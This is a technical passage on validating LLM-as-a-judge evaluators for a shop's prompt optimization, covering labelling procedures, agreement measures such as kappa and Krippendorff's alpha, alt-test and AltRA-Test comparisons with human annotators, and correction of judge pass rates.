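Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with one another but can't replace people.

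Raina and colleagues point out that alpha overstates how much the students disagreed. The students' ratings were within one point of each other in 87% of cases, but nearly all the ratings were high, so chance would produce much of that agreement. Suppose two raters each give a 5 to 60% of answers and a 4 to the rest. By chance they would differ on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of answers. If they actually differ on 44%, alpha is 1 − 0.44/0.48 ≈ 0.08, even though they are never more than one point apart.

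The low alpha also affects how to read the judges' correlations. If it roughly measures how reliable one student's ratings are, and the students' errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23.

Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about 70% of this ceiling, and the weakest judge's 0.16 is about a third. This rough calculation suggests that noisy human ratings account for much of the best judge's apparent failure. More students, or a scale that separated good answers better, would have made the test stronger.

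All three students and all three judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. The prompt that spelled out the court's legal test came first, with an average score of 4.45 from the students, and the prompt without guidance came last with 3.95. An optimizer needs this kind of agreement, although candidate prompts late in a search will usually differ by less than half a point.

Judges can also agree more without becoming more accurate, as *Agreement Without Alignment* found. On news summaries, clarifying the criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, but the rank correlation between their average scores and experts' ratings changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

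### A labelling procedure for the shop

The labellers should be support staff who know the shop's policy and have dealt with complaints. The developer who wrote the prompts shouldn't label, because they might recognize the prompts' style and have an interest in the result. Staff shouldn't grade anything that software can measure, such as length.

Before the actual labelling starts, two employees could grade about 30 drafts, note every fault and agree on written criteria. Most EvalGen participants picked criteria before grading, and one said afterwards, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." The shop should keep these practice drafts out of the calibration set, because the employees' standards will have changed during practice. When labelling starts, they should judge each criterion separately, because three of the nine EvalGen participants found it hard to keep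 all the criteria in mind while giving a single grade.

The calibration set should include drafts from several prompts. The shop might pick 50 customer messages and collect 150 drafts, one per message from each of the original prompt, a candidate from the middle of the search and the current leader. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one kind of confident false promise, which appears in 2% of the original prompt's drafts and 30% of the leader's. A sample of 100 drafts from the original prompt has a 13% chance of containing none, while 50 of the leader's drafts will contain about 15. The set should also include difficult messages, and *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for LLM judges, includes a question about whether the developer's set does.

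Because bad drafts are scarce, the shop may choose to label a larger share of the drafts that the judge failed. This distorts the error rates unless the shop weights each label by the number of drafts it represents. Suppose staff label 50 drafts that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. With the error rates from the original calibration table, about 6 of the first group and 33 of the second will be bad. Without weighting, the judge seems to catch 33 of 39 bad drafts, or 85%, when it actually catches half. If the judge passed 850 of 1,000 drafts, each labelled pass should count as 17 drafts and each labelled fail as 3.

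The software should shuffle the drafts and hide both the prompt and the judge's verdict. Someone who knows a draft came from the "improved" prompt may rate it more generously. Seeing the judge's reasons could also sway staff, as GPT-4o's explanations seem to have swayed participants in *Prompting in the Dark*, and the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

At least two people should independently label a shared subset, such as all three drafts for 20 of the messages. The shop can then compare the judge's kappa with theirs. Testing whether a judge could replace one of the labellers may require more people. Staff should discuss their disagreements only after everyone has finished labelling, and the shop should keep the original labels, because agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence that the criteria are clear. The labellers should work out whether someone made a slip,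 whether they read a criterion differently or whether both verdicts are reasonable. If they can't tell, the shop can show them the draft again a week later. Anyone who gives a different verdict the second time probably made a slip or was unsure.

For every failed draft, staff should write one sentence explaining why it failed and mark the words at fault. The reasons can expose wrong labels, as the reviewers' comments could have done in Wahi's compliance work. These reasons also help improve the criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) revises a rubric by comparing the comments a model writes using it with experts' comments on the same text.

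Staff should still write the final wording themselves and include short examples. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding examples to yes/no criteria improved agreement between judges and people by 3–4%, while having a language model expand the criteria reduced it by 15–20%.

When a criterion changes, staff need to recheck every draft it could affect. If they decide halfway through labeling that "should arrive by Friday" is an unsupported promise but don't correct the earlier labels, the shop will count the judge as wrong for following the new rule. Each label should therefore carry its date and the criteria version, and the criteria should stay fixed during a search.

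Standards can also shift when the written criteria stay the same. To compare two prompts, staff should label drafts from both in one shuffled batch, so that any shift affects both equally. To compare new results with those from months ago, the shop can mix in 50 drafts from the old batch as controls. Suppose staff passed 40 of these the first time and 35 now, a drop of ten points, while the pass rate for new drafts has fallen from 80% to 75%. The corrected change is

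(75 − 80) − (70 − 80) = +5 points,

so the drafts have probably improved slightly and the staff have become stricter. With only 50 controls, the correction could easily be off by several points.

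## Measuring agreement with humans: an audit of 21 judges

Once staff have labelled a calibration set, the company has to choose how to measure the judge's agreement with them, and that choice can make the same judge look excellent or mediocre. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. The researchers call such gaps "kappa deflation" and attribute them to chance agreement, but chance explains less than half of this gap.

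### The audit

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used the MT-Bench comparisons, 350 JudgeBench pairs, and RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

They also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench items. The last column below shows how well these repeated MT-Bench runs agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

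| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
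| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

### Why 84.9% agreement became a kappa of 0.51

The agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie. If the two remaining labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa should be

(0.849 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.70.

Chance correction therefore explains about 15 of the 34 points between 0.849 and 0.511. A kappa of 0.51 on the same comparisons would require chance agreement of 69%, which would happen if, for example, the people and the judge favored the same position and each chose it 81% of the time.

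The other 19 points probably come from ties. Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as a three-way split when they discuss kappa, so their kappas seem to include the ties that the agreement figures omit. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, people called a tie 24% of the time. At that rate, a judge that never calls a tie but matches people on 84.9% of the comparisons where people picked a winner would agree with them on 64.5% of all comparisons, for a kappa of about 0.43.

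RewardBench, which has no tied labels, supports this explanation. Chance correction predicts an average gap of 9 points across the 21 judges on RewardBench, where the actual gap is 10, and 17 points on MT-Bench, where the actual gap is 39. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, whereas Norman and colleagues explain the MT-Bench gap by arguing that they raise it. With three equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

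Chance correction alone can produce a gap this large when most items get the same label. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow complex instructions, compares three judges on the same items. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the items that needed a judge, but their kappa was only 0.64. About 90% of these items passed, so the two judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance. The shop's judge has a similar gap because most of the drafts in its calibration set are good.

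A team should compute agreement and kappa on the same items and state how it counted ties. In a prompt search, disagreement about ties does little harm unless the judge consistently breaks them the same way, such as by choosing the longer draft.

### Comparing the judge with another person

A kappa of 0.51 is less disappointing when compared with the agreement between people. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other on MT-Bench 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them, which would correspond to kappas of about 0.62 and 0.45 if the labels were balanced. About half of the 21 judges reached 0.45 on MT-Bench, so they agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have selected and counted the votes differently.

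Disagreement between people may also be why the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 there, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

Comparing a judge with people can be unfair if the judge is measured against a majority label and people are measured against other individuals. Suppose each employee labels 85% of drafts correctly, with independent errors. Two employees then agree on 74.5% of drafts, while the majority of three employees is right on about 94%. A judge that is also 85% accurate agrees with that majority on 81% of drafts, so it seems to beat the employees although it is no more accurate.

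*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each human rater with the pooled rating of the others. The paper reanalyses ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The best judge from each original study fell below this human baseline overall.

Some judges still seemed better than people on items that divided the raters. When the researchers put a held-out person in the judge's place on the code summaries, that person also seemed better than the other raters. Selecting items on which certain people disagree guarantees that those people will have low agreement, so the shop should compare its judge with staff on the whole calibration set, not just the disputed drafts.

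### Agreement in healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compares, judges matched experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The 21 judges on MT-Bench also averaged 83%, but this doesn't mean the two groups of judges are equally good, because the likelihood of agreeing by chance depends on the task. The lowest healthcare figure came from a task with four labels, where chance agreement is less likely than on a pass/fail verdict.

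Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across the ten studies compared on it. The study with the lowest kappa also reported 80% agreement, which looks much better than a kappa of 0.59.

The choice of human reference can matter even more. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The outputs being judged also matter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. The shop's judge could similarly get worse as the optimizer changes the drafts.

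### When a judge's ranking transfers

Llama 3.3 ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked just above it on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.48, but scored 0.78 on JudgeBench, compared with Llama's 0.28. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is noise. Judges with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench differ by only 0.007 in kappa on average, while a single judge's kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03. Comparing judges on the same items is somewhat more precise, but many of the middle ranks are still unreliable.

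Norman and colleagues' results show that some rankings transfer between benchmarks, although they conclude otherwise. The rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, whereas MT-Bench's correlation with each of them is about 0.50. Rankings seem to transfer well between tests in which one answer is clearly better, but less well between those tests and one based on personal preference.

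The shop's criteria include both kinds of question. Checking whether a refund promise matches the policy is closer to what JudgeBench tests, while rating politeness is closer to what MT-Bench tests. Public benchmarks can help the shop pick three or four judges to try, but it should make the final choice by testing them on its own drafts, separately for each criterion.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

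A perfectly repeatable judge can still be useless, for example if it always picks the answer on the left. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges on MT-Bench, even though both strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen also had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same problem with grades. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each graded 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave identical grades all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human grade were only 0.28 and 0.34. On average, LLaMA's grades were 23 points too high and Qwen's about 10.

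For a prompt search, the weak correlations are more worrying, since a constant bonus for every draft cancels out.

All the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so the exact figures may not apply to modern outputs. The nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is unusually high for a mix of tasks that includes writing. Poor answers may be hard to tell apart, but if that figure is right, these differed enough for people to rank them almost identically.

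An inconsistent judge can still be the better choice. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, but it would probably be much better than Qwen 3 8B at choosing correct answers. Repeated runs mainly show how much noise the company should expect.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the judge returns and how the company will use it:

| Question | Measure |
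|---|---|
| Can a pass/fail judge tell good drafts from bad ones? | Youden's J, with sensitivity and specificity |
| Does the judge agree with an employee as well as another employee does? | Kappa for both pairs, on the same drafts |
| Does a pairwise judge choose the draft that staff prefer? | Agreement without ties, plus both tie rates |
| Do the judge's grades put drafts in the right order? | Rank correlation among drafts for the same message |
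| Is the judge too generous? | Average difference from human grades |
| Does the judge put prompts in the right order? | Kendall's tau across prompts |

Kappa works for comparing the judge with an employee because both label the same drafts. J is better for choosing a pass/fail judge. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each ranking five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to J, identified the judge with the best ranking in 75% of the simulated choices, compared with 68% for raw accuracy. The simulation assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model, so it couldn't test what happens when one prompt exploits a judge's weakness. For pairwise judges, Collot and colleagues consider accuracy suitable because the labels are naturally balanced.

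A judge's grades can correlate strongly with human grades without matching them, which lowers kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 met its standard for human-like kappa. A judge that always gave one point more than staff could have a perfect correlation with their grades but never match them. It would still rank prompts correctly, so rejecting it for a low kappa would be a mistake.

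An overall correlation can also mislead. Suppose drafts about late parcels are usually good and drafts about warranties are usually poor. If a judge scores drafts only by topic, its scores will correlate with staff ratings, but they won't show which prompt produced the better warranty reply.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a judge's grades with reference labels for four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Picking the answer with the highest grade achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. In a separate test with two answers per request, pairwise comparison raised this share from 21% to 61%. An optimizer is less vulnerable to this weakness because it averages over many messages, but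 it still depends on differences between drafts for the same message.

Checking whether a judge ranks prompts in the same order as humans is the most direct test for optimization, but it also needs the most human labels. The shop's calibration set of 150 drafts covers only three prompts, so there are only three pairs to compare. With 50 labels per prompt, a human pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The set can therefore reveal a serious misranking but can't confirm the order of two prompts with similar pass rates.

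More verdicts from the same judge may not show which model ranks higher either. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models for which human votes showed a clear winner. With samples of 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably chose that winner in 22 pairs. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, failed to do so in 16 pairs even with up to 100 verdicts.

Adding a second judge catches only some errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one, so comparing them wouldn't have caught it. Combining either of them with Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left an answer for only 8 of the 23 pairs. A team without human labels can treat disagreement between judges as a warning, but it can't assume that judges who agree are right.

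### A minimum validation protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with saved responses turned off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
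5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B, but they aren't enough for prompt optimization. The protocol sets no minimum kappa and doesn't require comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. It also doesn't test whether formatting or padding changes the verdict, or whether the judge makes different errors under different prompts. A judge could pass every check and still favor prompts that produce confident false promises.

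Some of the checks also need changing for the shop. Its pass/fail judge grades one draft at a time, so position bias doesn't apply, and J should replace kappa as the main result. Repeating the test is inexpensive, but some current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't accept a temperature setting, so the company should repeat the test with the settings it will use in the search.

The shop should spend most of its labelling budget on its own drafts rather than on a second benchmark. It should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each of the three prompts in its calibration set, because overall agreement may not reveal that the judge misses more of the leading prompt's bad drafts.

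## Testing whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator

There is no agreed value of kappa or Youden's J above which a judge can replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes the alt-test, which gives a yes-or-no answer. It compares the judge with each annotator (a person who labels outputs) and checks which of the two agrees better with the other annotators. The test requires labels from several people but doesn't require known correct answers.

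### The alt-test step by step

Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each label the same 100 drafts pass or fail, and the judge labels them too. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each draft, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as Ana, and the share who gave the same label as the judge. For numerical grades, use the distance from the others' grades instead.
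2. Compute two advantage probabilities. The judge's is the proportion of drafts on which its share is at least as high as Ana's, and Ana's is the proportion on which the reverse holds. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's advantage probability is higher than Ana's minus an allowance, ε (epsilon).
4. Do the same for Ben and Cleo, and correct for having run three tests.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of annotators for whom the result in step 3 is still significant. The judge passes the test if this is 0.5 or more.

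The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained staff, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The statistic in step 3 is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is the person's advantage probability minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of the draft-by-draft differences, and n is the number of drafts. A strongly negative t favours the judge. With ε at 0.15, the shop's results might be:

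| Left out | Judge closer | Employee closer | Tie | Judge's advantage | Employee's advantage | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 10 | 12 | 78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| **Ben** | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.012 |
| **Cleo** | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.085 |

With three employees giving pass/fail labels, a draft can favor the judge or an employee over the other only if the remaining two employees agree. The judge loses to every employee on the 12 drafts where all three agreed with each other but not with the judge. It beats Ana on the 10 drafts where she disagreed with the other two employees and the judge agreed with them.

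The correction, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, sorts the p-values and compares them with rising thresholds (0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for three tests). Ana's and Ben's p-values are low enough but Cleo's isn't, so the winning rate is 2/3 and the judge passes.

Yet all three employees agreed with their colleagues more often than the judge did. The judge passes because ε allows a gap of that size. With the same labels, the winning rate would rise from 0 at ε = 0.1 to 1 at ε = 0.2, so the shop should choose ε before seeing any results. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every judge failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3.

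With three annotators, the winning rate can take only four values, so it is too coarse for comparing judges. Calderon and colleagues instead use each judge's average advantage probability, which is 0.88 here.

### Ten datasets and six judges

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, climate news, skin images and MT-Bench. Two of the models couldn't process images, which left 56 judge-dataset pairs. With a plain prompt, the judge passed in 25 of them. No judge passed for MT-Bench or a set of news summaries, but each of the other eight datasets had at least one that did. MT-Bench had only about two labels per item, so leaving out one annotator usually left a single person to compare with.

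Adding four graded examples to the prompt helped most with the summaries, where GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77 in repeated samples of three annotators and 100 items. The judges seem to have learned from the examples how generously people used the scale.

Results also varied by criterion within datasets. On the skin images, every judge passed the test for colour, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. This is another reason for the shop to test each criterion separately.

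Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and the t-test requires at least 30 items. With ε set to 0.1, judges that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items.

A useless judge can also score well on the test when most labels are the same. People gave 89% of the summaries the top grade for factual consistency, and Mistral had by far the highest advantage probability on that criterion because it also gave mostly top grades. Across all four criteria, the correlation between its grades and people's was only 0.12.

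The shop has the same problem because most of its drafts are good. Suppose all three employees fail the same 15 of 100 drafts, and each also fails four drafts that the other two pass. A judge that passes every draft loses to each employee on 15 drafts and beats each on four, a gap of 0.11. At an ε of 0.2, this gives p ≈ 0.018 for each employee and a winning rate of 1, although the judge's J is zero. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the items so that each label counts equally, which raises the gap to about 0.37 and makes the judge fail the test.

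### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can join a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees. Its Statistical Turing Test measures the group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces each person in turn with the judge and recomputes alpha. The judge passes if the average change, whether up or down, is reliably smaller than a set margin. That margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

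GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155). He et al. attribute the difference to the tasks, since fact-checking takes more knowledge than predicting whether people will like a film.

The numbers only partly support this. On the political statements, the judge hardly changed alpha, which was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the judge. The margin was the larger problem, because its standard deviation across runs (0.030) was nearly as large as its average (0.034). Random labels, with a p-value of 0.092, came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. Replacing one of 43 annotators has so little effect on alpha that the test barely distinguishes a good judge from a random one. The test also treats bootstrap samples (repeated random draws from the same items) as new data, so drawing more of them can lower the p-value without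 any new labels.

### AltRA-Test: different people, different items

Both tests need annotators who each label many of the same items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each. This made the alt-test's winning rate uninformative, so the paper reports the advantage probability instead.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test for such data. It needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't use the annotators' identities. The default version repeats these steps a few hundred times:

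1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and compute alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the judge's and compute alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin.

The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the samples. With three labels per item, the margin is

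margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha),

so the judge may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04.

The human alpha on the news summaries was 0.60. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65 and passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered it to 0.58, a drop within the margin, but failed because the uncertainty was too large.

The three tests differ in several ways:

| | Alt-test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
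|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge replaces** | Each annotator in turn | Each annotator in turn | One random label per item |
| **Allowance** | Fixed, by type of annotator | From the gap between two human groups | 10% of human disagreement |
| **Labels needed** | Three people, 50–100 shared items | Two groups of people, at least 80 shared items | Three labels per item, about 100 items |
| **Judge that agrees with people better than they agree with each other** | Can pass | Can fail | Can pass |

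The last row matters for the shop, which wants accurate verdicts and so has no reason to reject a judge for being more consistent than its staff.

### How often current judges pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). The number of passes rose to 95 (47%) when they counted each judge's best result from up to five kinds of prompt, though some of the extra passes may be due to chance.

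Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed it on the persuasiveness of arguments or the intensity of loneliness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, as did Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model. Tuning the judge prompts with GEPA didn't help the open models, which passed in 18.8% of cases with the tuned prompts and 19.8% with the step-by-step prompt.

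One dataset, of small photographs, also has correct labels, and people were 94% accurate on it. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers, but it doesn't settle how well the test works on politeness.

In simulations with 200 items, AltRA-Test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It accepted more of the better judges than the alt-test did at the same rate of wrong acceptances. Three of its designers also created the alt-test, so they had little reason to bias the comparison against the older test. With only two possible labels, however, AltRA-Test accepted 82% of the better judges. The shop uses pass/fail verdicts, so it may need more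 than 100 drafts, and each draft needs three labels.

The two tests often disagree on real data. On nine datasets where both could be run, with the alt-test's ε at 0.1, they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. The alt-test accepted 42 judges and AltRA-Test 44, so the kappa between the two tests is only about 0.44. AltRA-Test accepted nine judges on a dataset about irony, where the alt-test accepted none, and four on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where the alt-test accepted nine. A team that runs both tests and reports only the favourable result for each judge could justify using many more judges than either test accepts alone.

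### A typical annotator may be a poor standard

All three tests use people as the standard, so a judge can pass even if it makes as many mistakes as they do. If the shop's staff often overlook invented delivery dates and the judge does too, their agreement will look like a success. Forcing people to choose one label can also make the results misleading when both verdicts on a draft are reasonable.

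The test can pass a bad judge when agreement among the human annotators is very low. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that labelled at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed 62–92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The three law students who rated legal assessments in the study by Raina and colleagues had an alpha of 0.09, so a pass there would mean little. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good, because staff who share a misunderstanding of the refund policy will agree with each other.

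If one person knows the policy much better than the rest, the shop can use the alt-test's single-expert version, which compares how well the judge and ordinary staff match the expert. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses this version alongside the standard one on 45 solutions, with an ε of 0.20 for the expert's grades and 0.15 otherwise. A higher ε makes the test easier to pass, although the paper calls 0.20 the stricter setting.

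A judge can also pass the test against all annotators together and still disagree with some groups of them. In the chatbot safety data, four judges passed AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. If the shop's customers have different ideas of politeness, labels from a few similar employees won't show this.

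### Passing on today's drafts

The result applies only to the kind of outputs in the sample. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo labelled drafts from the original prompt, and the optimizer then finds a prompt that produces many confident false promises. On 100 of the new drafts, the three employees agree with each other but not with the judge 30 times, up from 12. If the judge still beats Ana on 10 drafts, the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.20. That exceeds the ε of 0.15, so the judge no longer wins against Ana, and it does even worse against Ben and Cleo. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which the models that write the answers change after the judge is trained.

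The shop should therefore repeat the test on drafts from the leading prompt. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for all the comparisons together, which would mean nine p-values for three prompts and three employees. The shop's 50 calibration drafts per prompt are probably too few. With 50 drafts and the same rates as in the first example, even Ana's result (p ≈ 0.03) would no longer be significant after correcting for three tests.

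A judge can also match people on single outputs but choose poorly between similar ones. In a pilot by Landesberg, a judge's grades correlated at 0.70 with the reference labels overall. But when the judge chose among four answers from the same system, it achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement over random choice.

Conversely, a judge that fails the alt-test may still be useful for optimization. The judge from the first calibration table disagreed with staff on 15 of 100 drafts. If three employees had agreed unanimously on every draft, it would fail the test at all three recommended values of ε. It would still rank two prompts correctly on average if its error rates were the same for both. The shop could then use its human labels to correct the judge's scores, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and not only to accept or reject the judge.

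## Correcting judge scores and comparing two prompts

When a judge passes 85% of a prompt's drafts, the true share of good drafts may be higher or lower. A shop that knows how often its judge errs can estimate that share from the pass rate. This works for a prompt whose drafts staff have labelled, but it can fail badly if the shop applies those error rates to another prompt.

### Working backwards from the pass rate

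The earlier formula for the pass rate of a prompt with a share *x* of good drafts simplifies to

expected pass rate = J × x + (1 − specificity),

where J is Youden's J. Solving for *x* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected score = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J.

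The shop's judge had a sensitivity of 0.9375 and a specificity of 0.50 in the first calibration table, so J is 0.4375. The formula corrects the judge's pass rate of 0.85 to (0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.4375 = 0.80. This necessarily matches the staff's count because the error rates came from the same 100 drafts. The formula is useful for the thousands of drafts that only the judge has scored.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, points out that raw judge scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. For the shop's judge, the bad drafts it passes and the good drafts it fails balance out when 89% of drafts are good. It passes too many drafts when the share of good ones is lower, and too few when the share is higher.

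The same idea extends to grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade for each grade people give. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades on a six-grade scale. It gave the fourth grade to about 312 of 1,000 items when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to about 265. But a six-grade table has many more error rates to estimate, so it needs more labels.

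### How certain the corrected score is

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge read a limited number of drafts and because staff labelled a limited number. Lee and colleagues combine the two:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/g] / J².

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* unlabelled drafts, *x* is the corrected score, and *b* and *g* are the numbers of bad and good drafts in the calibration set. If the judge passes 85% of 2,000 unlabelled drafts, the three terms in the brackets are about 0.00006, 0.00050 and 0.00047. The calibration labels therefore account for 94% of the uncertainty, and running the judge on another 10,000 drafts would barely reduce it.

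Dividing by J² makes the variance about five times as large. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.95. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is less precise than if the shop ignored the judge and used only its 100 labels, which would give an interval of about 0.72 to 0.88.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for this correction to beat the labels alone, even with unlimited judge calls. If 80% of drafts are good, the requirement rises to about 89%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task too.

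The split between good and bad drafts also affects the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about 10 drafts of each kind first and then choosing the remaining numbers so that

b / g ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

For the shop this is about one half, which means labelling 33 bad drafts and 67 good ones instead of 20 and 80. That reduces the margin of error only from 14 to 13.6 points. Staff can't tell which drafts are bad before labelling them, so finding 33 would take about 165 labels. Labelling more of the drafts that the judge marked as failing would find them faster, but the shop would then have to weight the labels.

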